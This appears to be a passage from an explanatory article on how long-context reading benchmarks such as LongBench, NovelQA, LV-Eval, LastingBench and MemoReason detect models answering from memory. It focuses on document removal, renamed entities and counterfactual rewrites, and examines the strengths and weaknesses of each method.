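| Code repositories | 50 | 34.0 → 56.0 | 38.0 → 46.0 | 34.0 → 50.0 | 34.0 → 28.0 | 22.0 → 32.0 |
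| Structured data | 33 | 18.2 → 51.5 | 6.1 → 48.5 | 12.1 → 42.4 | 21.2 → 24.2 | 6.1 → 30.3 |
| All | 503 | 33.1 → 50.1 | 27.6 → 44.3 | 30.0 → 39.4 | 26.2 → 30.2 | 25.8 → 30.0 |

GPT-4o scored 33.1% overall without the documents and 50.1% with them, but the gain differed greatly between tasks. On single-document questions, it answered 70 of 175 correctly without the document and 85 with it. On questions about several documents, it went from 32 of 125 to 55. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the documents, novels and code repositories in training. That fits the single-document result, since 72 of those 175 questions concern novels.

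It also fits the tasks with the largest gains. "Learning from the prompt" covers user guides, vocabulary books for the languages Kalamang and Zhuang, and sets of labelled examples. A model is likely to have memorised little of this material. To prevent recall, Bai and colleagues replaced the names in the data for 15 of the 33 structured-data questions.

The evidence is weaker for code. Random guessing on 50 four-option questions would score between 13% and 37% about 95% of the time, so chance may explain the scores of the three models that got 34% without the repository. GLM-4-Plus scored 38%, just outside that range. For the 175 single-document questions, the range is 19% to 31%, and the three larger models all scored above it.

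GPT-4o's 38.5% on dialogue history is an example of a score to distrust. The model answered 15 of 39 questions correctly, but the questions are about records of conversations between AI agents or between a user and an assistant, which it is unlikely to have memorised. It may have picked up cues in the options or been lucky. Random guessing would get 15 or more right about one time in 20, and the table has 30 such scores.

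In four cells the model did worse with the document than without it. GLM-4 9B answered 17 of the 50 code questions correctly without the repository and 14 with it. On dialogue history, Llama 3.1 8B fell from nine correct answers to seven and Qwen2.5 72B from 11 to ten. Llama also fell from 20 to 19 on learning from the prompt. These models were close to guessing either way, so chance is enough to explain drops of one to three questions. Truncation may also have lowered the code score, because the median repository had 167,000 words and the window held only 128,000 tokens, so the model often saw just the beginning and end.

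Bai and colleagues also checked whether a person could find the answers to 70 of the questions on the web. For 67 of them, 15 minutes of searching turned up no answer, and the researchers concluded that memorised web data could not answer most of the benchmark. This suggests that few answers had leaked, but it is weaker evidence about novels, because a model that remembers the plot can work out the order of events or the murderer's motive even if nobody has posted the answer.

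### Old films and newer models

The models in those tests date from 2024 or earlier. The closest comparison for newer models is *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which uses films instead of documents. It has 779 four-option questions about 61 films from 1929 to 1963, all box-office successes in their day and probably out of copyright. In one test, three leading models received only the question and the film's title and year. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 40.7% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4% and GPT-5.5 38.8%. The study has no scores for these three models with the films, so it is unknown how much watching the films would have raised their scores.

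Bamman and colleagues then removed the questions that the most models had answered correctly, until the three models' average fell to 25%. This removed 151 questions and left 628. The scores imply that all three models had answered practically every removed question correctly. Before the cut, the models had about 926 right answers in total, and an average of 25% on the remaining 628 questions is 471. The difference is 455, or about three per removed question. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 12 of the original 779 questions. Luck therefore explains few of the 151 removals, though shared cues in the wording could explain more.

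The removal stopped when the average reached 25%, so the set could still include questions that one or two of the models could answer from memory. As a further check, Bamman and colleagues gave five other models the remaining questions without the films, and they scored between 20.4% and 26.6%. One, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 26.6% to 61.1% when it had the full film with sound. People who had watched the films scored 82.0% on a sample of the original questions.

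About 40% is well below GPT-4's 60.94% on NovelQA, even though the film study used much newer models. The difference between films and novels probably explains this better than any loss of knowledge. Training data can include the entire text of a classic novel, but much of a film is images, which get into text only if someone describes them. One question asks where the camera is as the reporter Hildy enters to interview a prisoner in *His Girl Friday*, a detail few people would have written down. Scores can still be higher on other films. Bamman and colleagues cite an earlier film benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3% from titles and dates, where guessing would earn 50%.

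### Plot, detail and the size of the model

The removed film questions suggest that the models knew more about topics that people often write about. The cut removed 39% of the questions about how a film represents gender and social groups and 24% of those about symbolism, but only 13% of those about setting. Critics and students write about the first two. For example, many websites discuss whether individual films pass the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. Hardly anyone writes about details of setting such as which rooms the camera never enters. The differences are smaller in the larger categories, with 21% of plot questions and 17% of character questions removed, and the 39% amounts to only 14 questions.

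Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a model will remember a novel's main plot better than its small details, because the films, reviews and fan fiction in its training data repeat the plot and leave out the details. With the novel in its prompt, GPT-4 gave correct free-form answers to 64% of ordinary questions about a single passage and 38% of questions about minor details. The gap could equally be because small details are hard to find in a long text.

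Bamman and colleagues also checked whether a film's fame affected how models did on the filtered questions. Films with more Google results were, if anything, slightly harder for Gemini 3 Flash, even with the footage. This is weak evidence against the idea that fame helps recall, because the filter had already removed the questions that all three leading models could answer, and famous films may have lost the most questions.

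*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested whether several models could judge claims true or false with no evidence. All of them beat chance on three datasets, and accuracy varied more between the datasets than between the models. Scores were highest on claims about climate change and lowest on HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. As with MuSiQue, the combined facts were not easy to recall, even though they came from a well-known source.

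Larger models generally answer more questions correctly from memory. *OKBench* (2025), which generates fresh question sets automatically, reports free-answer scores for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. With no passage, the score rose from 4.6% for the one-billion-parameter model to 17.2% for the 27-billion one. With just the passage containing the answer, the two models scored 70.1% and 89.8%. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the trend, scoring 2.7% with no passage, less than a Llama model with three billion parameters, perhaps because it declined to answer more often. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models, and found that the larger versions also answered more questions from memory, while the smaller ones gained more from having a passage.

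Today's models would therefore probably score higher without the documents on LongBench, NovelQA and LongBench v2 than the models in the tables did, at least where the sources are famous. They may remember the sources better, but newer models may also have trained on LongBench's questions and answers, which have been public since 2023. Wang and colleagues withheld NovelQA's reference answers to guard against this, but a model can still learn the novels.

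## How do tests with altered facts work, and how far do scores fall?

A test with altered facts keeps the document in the prompt, unlike document removal, but changes what it states. In the edited *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, Winston buys a brass candlestick. A model that answers from memory will give the original fact instead of the altered one in the text.

Testers make the change in two ways. Entity replacement gives new names to people, places or dates throughout the document and its questions, so the text stays coherent but is about nobody the model has heard of. Counterfactual rewriting keeps the familiar names and changes what the document states about them, so the text contradicts what the model learned. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the junk shop belongs to a Mr Charrington, and either design could alter that:

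| Version | Document | Question | Answer from the document | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Winston Smith buys the paperweight from Mr Charrington | Who sells Winston Smith the paperweight? | Mr Charrington | Mr Charrington |
| Entity replacement | Peter Hale buys the paperweight from Mr Dunmore | Who sells Peter Hale the paperweight? | Mr Dunmore | None, or Mr Charrington if the model recognises the plot |
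| Counterfactual | Winston Smith buys the paperweight from Mr Dunmore | Who sells Winston Smith the paperweight? | Mr Dunmore | Mr Charrington |

The question about Peter Hale does little to trigger a memory, so the model has to find the answer in the text. Because the question about Winston Smith triggers the memory as much as before, the model has to give the document's answer instead of the remembered one. A model can therefore read the passage correctly and still fail the counterfactual version by answering from memory.

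A different weakness of renaming is that it leaves many answers unchanged. The correct answer to "What does Peter Hale buy?" is still a glass paperweight, so a model that recognises Orwell's plot despite the new names can answer from memory and be marked right.

Which wrong answers a model gives also matters. *Encode Once, Answer Many* tests a way of loading a document into a model's weights instead of its prompt. It edits passages to contradict facts the model already knows, such as the location of a famous landmark, and counts answers that match the edited fact separately from those that match the original. In another test, it puts a different invented value for one fact in each of two otherwise identical copies of a passage, then asks the same question about both. A model that gives the right invented value each time must have got it from the document, since it could not have learned either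 value in training.

### Novels under new names

*∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also written InfiniteBench, tests models on "fake novels". Annotators replaced prominent entities, such as the main characters' names, with unrelated ones in the text, the questions and the answers. The English part has 351 free-answer questions and 229 four-option questions, on novels averaging nearly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 answered 67.25% of the four-option questions correctly.

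Zhang and colleagues report no scores on the original novels, so it is hard to know how well changing the names kept models from answering from memory. They wanted questions that need details from all over a book, such as how much a character spent on lunch in total or what colour dress she wore at a second meeting. These answers are not names, so renaming does not change them. Only the prominent names were swapped, so a model could still recognise the book from its plot, dialogue and minor characters. Zhang and colleagues left a few new or little-known novels unaltered because models could not identify them. Running the same identification check on the renamed books would have shown whether models still recognised them.

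*XL2Bench* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares scores on original novels with scores on versions whose names, places and times were changed, but for only one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B. A language model extracted these details from each chapter and wrote replacements, which the researchers applied throughout the text and the tasks. On Chinese novels, the score for describing characters fell from 21.98 to 3.33, and the score for summarising chapters fell from 17.22 to 5.11. The score for counting chapters stayed at 53.33, and the score for finding which chapter a passage came from fell only from 6.85 to 6.76. Ni and colleagues conclude that replacing these details reduces the effect of contamination.

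That would explain why tasks without names held steady, but another of their results casts doubt on it. In a different version, they kept the original names and inserted an unrelated short story as an extra chapter. The character-description score then fell to 2.49, lower than with renaming. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the inserted story added some tasks of its own. Still, the model could have recognised the novel as easily as before, so losing the ability to answer from memory is a poor explanation for such a large fall. Whatever caused that fall may have lowered the scores in the renamed version too.

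### LV-Eval's hand-made replacements

For *LV-Eval*, Yuan and colleagues had five master's students alter the text. Given a question and its answer, the students chose keywords or phrases and wrote a substitute for each. They made the substitutions throughout the document, question and answer, then checked the altered text for conflicts and revised the substitutions until none remained. They wrote 1,924 substitution rules for six of the benchmark's 11 datasets.

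An altered fact can easily conflict with the rest of the document. If an annotator changes "Paris" to "Oslo", a later mention of "the French capital" will contradict the new text. The guidelines recommended changing words without synonyms, because it is hard to catch every synonym in a long document.

The guidelines also allowed the new text to contradict common knowledge, as long as the document still gave the answer and was consistent about it. *LV-Eval* therefore mixes the two designs, with some substitutions making a passage unfamiliar and others making it false. Yuan and colleagues report that some models identified the false statements and gave the real facts instead. They reasonably count this as a failure to follow instructions, since the prompt tells the model to rely only on the text, though a model that rejects an altered fact has evidently read it.

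Yuan and colleagues tested several models on 124 Wikipedia questions with and without the replacements. The models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but few studies report how models score without the document both before and after an alteration. Each cell in the table gives the score with the original wording, then the score with the replacements. In both cases, the documents also contain decoys, which are statements that resemble the evidence but don't answer the question.

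| Model | No document | 16,000-word document | 64,000 words | 256,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 16.11 → 6.06 | 33.32 → 23.55 | 11.00 → 9.94 | 8.09 → 2.01 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 12.24 → 4.96 | 27.06 → 16.98 | 17.57 → 9.02 | 10.88 → 6.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.52 → 2.43 | 6.29 → 3.99 | 3.37 → 1.84 | 1.57 → 0.75 |

With the original wording, Yi-6B scored higher with no document (16.11) than with 64,000 words of text containing the evidence (11.00). After the replacements, it scored slightly higher with the document than without it. The replacements lowered its score by 9.8 points on the shortest documents, about the same as the 10.1 points it lost with no document. We would expect similar losses if the replacements had removed remembered answers without affecting the model's ability to use the text.

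The effect of the replacements varied with document length and dataset. Yuan and colleagues describe the losses as fairly consistent across lengths, but Yi-6B's score at 32,000 words rose from 16.89 to 18.94 after the replacements. ChatGLM3-6B's score barely changed on the shortest documents in a Chinese dataset of questions about mixed documents, falling from 33.24 to 32.38. The researchers had already removed questions answerable by common sense from that dataset.

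The clearest case of recitation comes from *LV-Eval*'s simplest test, which has one English question. The answer is in a single sentence that the researchers inserted at 200 evenly spaced places in text from books. ChatGLM3-6B and LongChat-7B both have 32,000-token windows, so 256,000 words of text must be truncated to fit, and a model that relies on reading can score at most about 12.5%. Without decoys, ChatGLM3-6B scored 13.00% both with the original wording and with the keywords replaced, while LongChat-7B fell from 85.75% to 7.00%.

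LongChat-7B must have had the fact in memory and stated it whether or not the text included the sentence. ChatGLM3-6B seems to have answered only when the text included it. The test used one question, so it can't show how often either model behaves this way, but it very clearly distinguishes answers read from the text from answers recalled from memory.

Changing only the names in a text can still lower newer models' scores. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on recognising mock politeness, replaced the characters' names in 170 short scenes and kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. It used two different sets of pseudonyms, so that the result would not depend on a quirk of one set, and dropped items whose answers depended on a name. Across 508 multiple-choice questions, four of the five models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average, with the largest loss for Qwen3.8-Max,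 and the fifth kept its accuracy. The original names may have helped models recall the scenes, or the pseudonyms may have been harder to follow.

### How LastingBench rewrites a benchmark

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, use counterfactual rewriting to repair existing benchmarks. They applied it to four datasets from LongBench: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and the English part of MultiFieldQA. The procedure has four steps:

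1. **Detection.** DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answers the question without the document, then a reworded version with the document, then a contradictory version with the document. The contradictory version changes the question's meaning so that the original answer should no longer be right. The program flags the item if the model gives the original answer with no document, misses it on the reworded question, or repeats it on the contradictory one.
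2. **Locating the evidence.** The model answers the reworded question step by step and quotes the sentences it relied on. The program combines the question, answer and reasoning into a search query and retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning. If the model cannot answer from those passages alone, the program searches again.
3. **Rewriting.** A language model invents a plausible wrong answer and edits the evidence sentences to support it, changing only what it has to. It produces several versions.
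4. **Selection.** The program picks one version by a perplexity score and puts it into the document.

A model can pass the check in step 2 by remembering the answer, which is the problem the procedure is meant to fix. If it passes with the wrong passages, the program will rewrite sentences that were never the evidence.

Step 4 relies on perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

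PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token given everything before it) )

where Σ is the sum over all the tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Predictable text scores lower. Fang and colleagues score each rewritten passage C by how much it lowers the perplexity of the question q:

score(C) = PPL(q) − PPL(q given C)

They choose the passage with the highest score. PPL(q) is the same for every candidate, so this is the passage that makes the question easiest to predict. If the question has a perplexity of 20 on its own, 12 after one rewrite and 8 after another, the program will choose the second rewrite. They take a high score to indicate a strong contradiction of what the model knows, but the question doesn't contain the new answer, so a passage can score highest by sharing words or a subject with the question, however mildly it contradicts the model's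 memory. The perplexity of the new answer would measure conflict more directly.

### How far the scores fell

The scores below are for HotpotQA. For the last two columns, a model rewrote the evidence in the documents, using a randomly chosen answer in the first of the two and the full LastingBench procedure in the second.

| Model | No document | Original document | Random rewrite | LastingBench rewrite |
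|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Fang and colleagues call this measure exact match, but it most likely accepts any answer that contains the reference. It can't require the two to be identical, because an identical answer has an F1 of 1, so average exact match would never exceed average F1. On the original 2WikiMultihopQA, Microsoft's Phi-4 has an exact match of 0.63 and an F1 of only 0.23.

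All 11 models that Fang and colleagues tested scored lower on HotpotQA after the rewriting, by 0.06 to 0.30. The program had rewritten only 71% of the entries. If GPT-4o's score on the other entries stayed the same, its overall drop of 0.24 means a drop of about 0.34 on the rewritten ones. Ten of the 11 models scored lower on 2WikiMultihopQA, including Qwen3-32B, which fell from 0.83 to 0.53, and nine scored lower on MultiFieldQA.

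MuSiQue is the most informative dataset because the results there were mixed. Five models fell, five rose and one stayed the same. Fang and colleagues report no-document scores on MuSiQue for nine of the models, and these track the changes closely:

| Model | No-document score | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.14 | −0.07 |
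| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | +0.05 |

Scores fell most for the models that could answer the most questions from memory, as expected if the rewriting blocks recall. This pattern is better evidence for LastingBench than the size of the falls on HotpotQA, although most of the models at the top of the table also started with the highest scores, so they had the most to lose. The gains at the bottom of the table suggest that rewriting sometimes makes a question easier, perhaps because the edited sentences state the answer more directly. If rewriting also made some HotpotQA questions easier, the falls there understate the effect of blocking recall.

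The scores record only how often a model gave the new answer. The published figures do not show whether a wrong answer was the old one, a third answer or a refusal, a distinction that *Encode Once, Answer Many* does make. Some of the old answers might be defensible, because LastingBench edits the passages it retrieves but has no conflict check like the one in *LV-Eval*. If another passage repeats the original fact, the document will support both answers. *MemoReason* (2026) adds that regenerating a passage can change its sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning needed, so the new question may be easier or harder than the original.

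### What the detection step detects

LastingBench flagged and rewrote 81% of the entries in 2WikiMultihopQA, 77% in MultiFieldQA, 71% in HotpotQA and 61% in MuSiQue. These rates are far higher than models' scores without the document. On 2WikiMultihopQA, none of the nine models tested could answer more than 35% of the questions that way. DeepSeek-R1, which did the flagging, was not among the nine and may know more, but the gap is probably mainly due to flagging every entry that failed any one of the three checks. If each check independently flagged 40% of the entries, together they would flag 78%.

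One of the checks also flags questions that are merely hard. Fang and colleagues describe the sign of memorisation as a right answer to the original question and a wrong one to the reworded version. But their published algorithm flags every item on which the model gets the reworded question wrong, even if it got the original wrong too. LastingBench rewrote 81% of entries, but that figure doesn't measure how many had leaked.

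The contradictory questions have a different problem. The document still contains the original answer, so a model that misses the change in the question may pick that answer out of the text. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of these questions, Qwen2.5-32B to 37% and Phi-4 to 34%. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that models rely heavily on memorised answers. But Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4 could each produce only 27% of the answers without the document, so memory can hardly explain all the original answers they gave.

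GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 knew the most original answers but repeated them least, on 18% and 13% of the contradictory questions. The test seems to measure how carefully a model reads the question, because if it measured memory, these two models should have had some of the highest rates. The scoring may also inflate the counts, because a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference would accept one that mentions the original answer in order to reject it.

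Rewording gave the least consistent results of the three. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.50 and Qwen3-32B from 0.83 to 0.58. GPT-4o stayed at 0.72, and four models improved, including Phi-4, which rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Fang and colleagues attribute the falls to lost memorisation, but that doesn't explain the gains. It also doesn't fully explain Qwen3-8B's fall of 0.33, because the model had scored only 0.27 on the original questions with no document. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. An example command in the *LastingBench* code guide runs this kind of check on 100 questions, where a change of 0.03 is three questions.

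Studies of reworded questions in other fields also suggest caution. *RePro* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems and found that many models lost accuracy, while some improved on certain problems. It treats these changes as sensitivity to the new wording, not as proof of contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether the new wording is simply harder by counting the rewrites that cause more than one model to fail, as a harder rewrite should. It found four such rewrites among school mathematics problems, where 3.37 were expected by chance, and three among science questions, where 0.70 were expected. Fang and colleagues could run the same count on their reworded questions.

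They also conclude that leakage is getting worse, because the Qwen3 models' scores fell much more than the Qwen2.5 models' when the questions were reworded, but the other checks don't support this. Without the document, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B both scored 0.28 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 0.27 and 0.26 respectively on HotpotQA. On the contradictory HotpotQA questions, the newer model repeated the original answer less often (21% against 37%).

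### Random and selected rewrites

LastingBench compared its own rewrites of the documents with random rewrites. Averaged over ten models, the HotpotQA score was 0.60 with the original documents, 0.45 with random rewrites and 0.41 with LastingBench's. About three quarters of the fall therefore came from making the document support a different answer, and the rest depended on which answer and wording the procedure chose. For Llama 3.1 70B, nearly all of the fall depended on that choice: it scored 0.46 with the original documents, 0.44 with random rewrites and 0.31 with LastingBench's. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with LastingBench's rewrites (0.48) than with random ones (0.42).

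Both kinds of rewrite contradict the original fact, so a model that answered only from memory would fail on both, and one that answered only from the text would do equally well on both if they were equally clear. The extra quarter must come from something else, though Fang and colleagues present the lower scores as a sign that their rewrites resist cheating better. A plausible wrong answer may be easier to confuse with other names in the document, or some rewrites may make a model more likely to follow the text over its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a laboratory study of knowledge conflict, found that a fluent passage elaborating a false claim made all 31 models tested more likely to adopt it than a bare statement did. The size of a fall therefore depends partly on how the tester writes the false text, and the same model could lose quite different amounts on two benchmarks for that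 reason.

Fang and colleagues hope that their rewritten datasets will also be harder to memorise in future. They trained four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMultihopQA and found that the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from, stayed higher on the rewritten version. This shows, as expected, that the false facts were harder to predict, but a model can still learn them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for *LV-Eval*, because its altered data are public and a developer could train on them to get a high score. For example, a model trained on the edited Orwell could answer "Mr Dunmore" from memory, as other models answer "Mr Charrington", and be scored as if it had read the text.

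## Does a lower score on an altered document show that the model was recalling answers?

A model can score lower on an altered document because it was recalling answers that the changes made wrong, or because it had trouble with invented names or a badly edited sentence. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs to ask the same questions about the original and the altered text, then examine the model's wrong answers.

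Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, compared scores on two different sets of questions. For the first set, they rewrote 300 Wikipedia passages, replacing names and other key words, and had GPT-4 write 900 questions about the rewritten passages. The second set was 900 existing questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4's F1 was 82.3 on the HotpotQA questions and 62.8 on the new questions that, like HotpotQA's, required combining two facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that memory inflated the HotpotQA score. *MemoReason* objects that the new questions may have been harder, which could account for the whole gap. This objection seems right, since nothing in the comparison rules out that explanation.

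### The same question about a real and an invented text

*MemoReason* turns 100 real texts into templates. Most are introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, and some are news reports. The researchers marked the names, numbers and dates that a program could replace, then wrote rules to keep the altered text coherent. If the original divides 14 casualties into nine injured and five dead, the new figures must also add up. Events must keep their order, and new numbers must stay near the old ones to avoid implausible results, such as a person living to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them. They had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs.

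The program then made ten fictitious versions of each text, using invented names that do not appear in web searches. In one, a country called Velanthor regains its freedom in 1938, and Tarvien Molquesp founds its current system of government in 1949. The original is evidently the article on France, which was liberated in 1944 and where Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958.

Each text has 12 questions. Four have answers that change with the replacements, and four have answers that stay the same. The other four ask for something the text does not state, so the right response is "Cannot be determined". Each group has one extractive question, whose answer the model can copy from the text, and three reasoning questions, which require arithmetic, working with dates or some other inference. The prompt tells the model to use only the document.

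Answers to questions about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,200 questions provide less evidence than 1,200 independent ones would. *MemoReason* accounts for this by resampling whole documents. It repeatedly draws a random set of documents, keeps all the questions about each, and recalculates the difference in scores. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

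### Every model did worse

The accuracy columns below cover all the questions. The error ratio is the model's error rate on the fictitious texts divided by its error rate on the originals. The last two columns cover only reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Original texts (%) | Fictitious texts (%) | Error ratio | Fall on changed answers (points) | Shortcut Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
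| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 1.78 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 1.53 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 1.36 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 1.34 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 1.25 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.11 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.06 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 1.28 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
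| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 1.09 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

On reasoning questions whose answers change, all nine models' scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. Claude's overall score fell by only 3.37 points, but that increased its error rate by more than three-quarters, from 4.33% to 7.70%. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the smallest overall falls because it was often wrong on both versions of the document.

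More reasoning did not close the gap between scores on the original and fictitious versions. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its accuracy on both versions but widened the gap from 3.1 to 4.4 points. High effort lowered both scores and left the gap unchanged. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before answering, beat the Instruct model by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions but by only 12.6 on the fictitious ones.

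*MemoReason* also tested texts with only some of the entities replaced. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose to about half, then partly recovered as it rose further. The paper suggests that a half-altered text is especially hard because it states false things about people and places the model still recognises. The evidence for this is weak, because six of seven models recovered by only 0.42 to 0.87 points from their lowest score, and the paper acknowledges that recoveries this small do not establish statistical significance. Claude's lowest score, 91.88%, also came with 80% of the entities replaced, not half.

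### What the models answered instead

If a model skips the reasoning and recites a stored answer, its wrong answers on the fictitious text should often match the answers for the original text. Asked how many years separated Velanthor's liberation from its new system of government, it would say 14, the figure for France, instead of 11. *MemoReason* presents the Shortcut Rate as the share of a model's failures on fictitious texts in which the model gave the original answer. On reasoning questions, this rate ranges from 1.0% to 3.2%.

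*MemoReason* concludes that familiarity helps models reason about a text, but direct recall is not the main cause of their failures. Researchers call this general advantage a familiarity effect. A model might keep track of who did what more easily in a passage about France than in one about the fictional Velanthor, even if it has never stored the answer to the question.

The low rates are less decisive than they look, partly because of how the researchers average them. For a follow-up experiment, *MemoReason* calculates the rate for each question separately, then averages over all the questions. A question the model never failed counts as zero. The main figures seem to use the same method. Claude's rate on extractive questions, for example, is 1.0% with 41 failures, which would be less than half an answer if the rate were a simple share of those failures.

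This averaging lowers the rate most for strong models, which have many questions with no failures. Claude's 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions means the rates for individual questions add up to about six. Each question has ten fictitious versions, so between 7 and 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers, or 2% to 19%, must have been the original answers. The same calculation gives upper limits of 3% to 15% for the other eight models. Original answers were therefore a minority of every model's failures, but their share could have been several times the published rate.

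The Shortcut Rate also misses partial recall. A model might remember that the Fifth Republic dates from 1958, read 1938 in the text as the year of liberation, and answer 20. That answer comes partly from memory, but it is neither the old answer nor the new one. (OLMo 3 7B Instruct actually answered 9. It gave no working, so there is no telling where the number came from.)

### Why a low rate does not rule out recall on the original

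The biggest difficulty is that the question about Velanthor mentions nothing the model has stored facts about. Suppose a model can work out 89% of the answers by reading either version of the text. On the original, it recalls most of the answers it can't work out, and scores 97%. On the fictitious version, memory can't help, so it scores 89% and its errors are refusals and bad guesses. Its Shortcut Rate would be close to zero, even though recall caused the whole gap between the two scores.

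Those are roughly Claude's scores. It failed 325 of the 3,000 fictitious versions of the reasoning questions with changing answers, so it got 89% right. That was a fall of 7.8 points, so it got about 97% right on the originals.

Changing a name can stop a model from recalling a fact that is still in its weights. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the same facts using different names for the same subject. Spelling variants made little difference to the answers, but alternative names and abbreviations changed them much more often. An invented name is even less likely to prompt the model to recall the fact.

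*MemoReason* partly meets this objection by testing four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The question mentions France again, so a model relying on memory should give the original answer, but the Shortcut Rates were only 1.95% to 3.22%. Allowing for the averaging, original answers can account for at most about 28% of Claude's failures. The share would have been about 70% if Claude had been getting answers from memory in the way just described and had kept doing so when the text disagreed.

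That makes simple recall an unlikely explanation for most of the drop in Claude's score. It doesn't quite rule recall out, because a model might have used its memory freely on the original text but may stop relying on it when unfamiliar dates appear beside a familiar name.

Recall can also partly survive renaming, in which case the drop in score understates how much the model was recalling. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) gave three models 200 excerpts from well-known TV series, films and novels and asked where each came from. The models identified 94% to 98% of the excerpts with the original names, 52% to 58% when the characters had other English names, and 24% to 40% when they had Chinese names. When the names were replaced with labels like "P0" and "P1", the models identified 22% to 56%, depending on the model.

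How much renaming lowers a model's score depends heavily on the task. When Jiang and Ferraro replaced the names, GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing which character was speaking fell from 78.2% to 32.0%, even though they supplied short descriptions of the characters. On questions about dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, its score fell only from 44.3 to 38.6. Models may well have memorised who says a famous line, but a fan of the show would also use a good deal of general knowledge about the characters, and renaming takes away both.

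The case for a familiarity effect is also open to doubt, because *MemoReason* found no support for it in a test of OLMo 3 7B Think. If familiar names help, scores should fall most when a program replaces names that are very common in the model's training data. The correlation between name frequency and the size of the fall was −0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.03. However, the test averaged frequency over all the names in a text, which is a crude measure of familiarity.

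### Unfamiliar names

Invented names can make a task harder for a model even when the task needs no stored facts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether a model could tell if two written names referred to the same person. When the names were new combinations of real name parts, the model correctly rejected nearly every non-matching pair, but it also recognised fewer of the matching pairs. A model that fails to match names in this way would do worse on a fictitious document even if it had recalled nothing from the original.

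Real names don't consistently raise scores, though. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced synthetic names with common real ones, and scores rose in some languages and models and fell in others. In *MemoReason*, restoring the real names helped Claude very little on the reasoning questions with changing answers. It failed 307 times with the real names kept and 325 times with everything replaced. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed more often with the real names, 825 times versus 745.

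A tester can check whether strange names are lowering the score by adding a third version with real but obscure names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, uses this three-way design with famous, obscure and invented people and places. The invented names are about as long as the famous ones, because a name split into more pieces might be harder for the model to process. If the obscure names lower the score as much as the invented ones do, the odd look of the invented names isn't the cause. A second set of pseudonyms, like the one in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, is a further safeguard.

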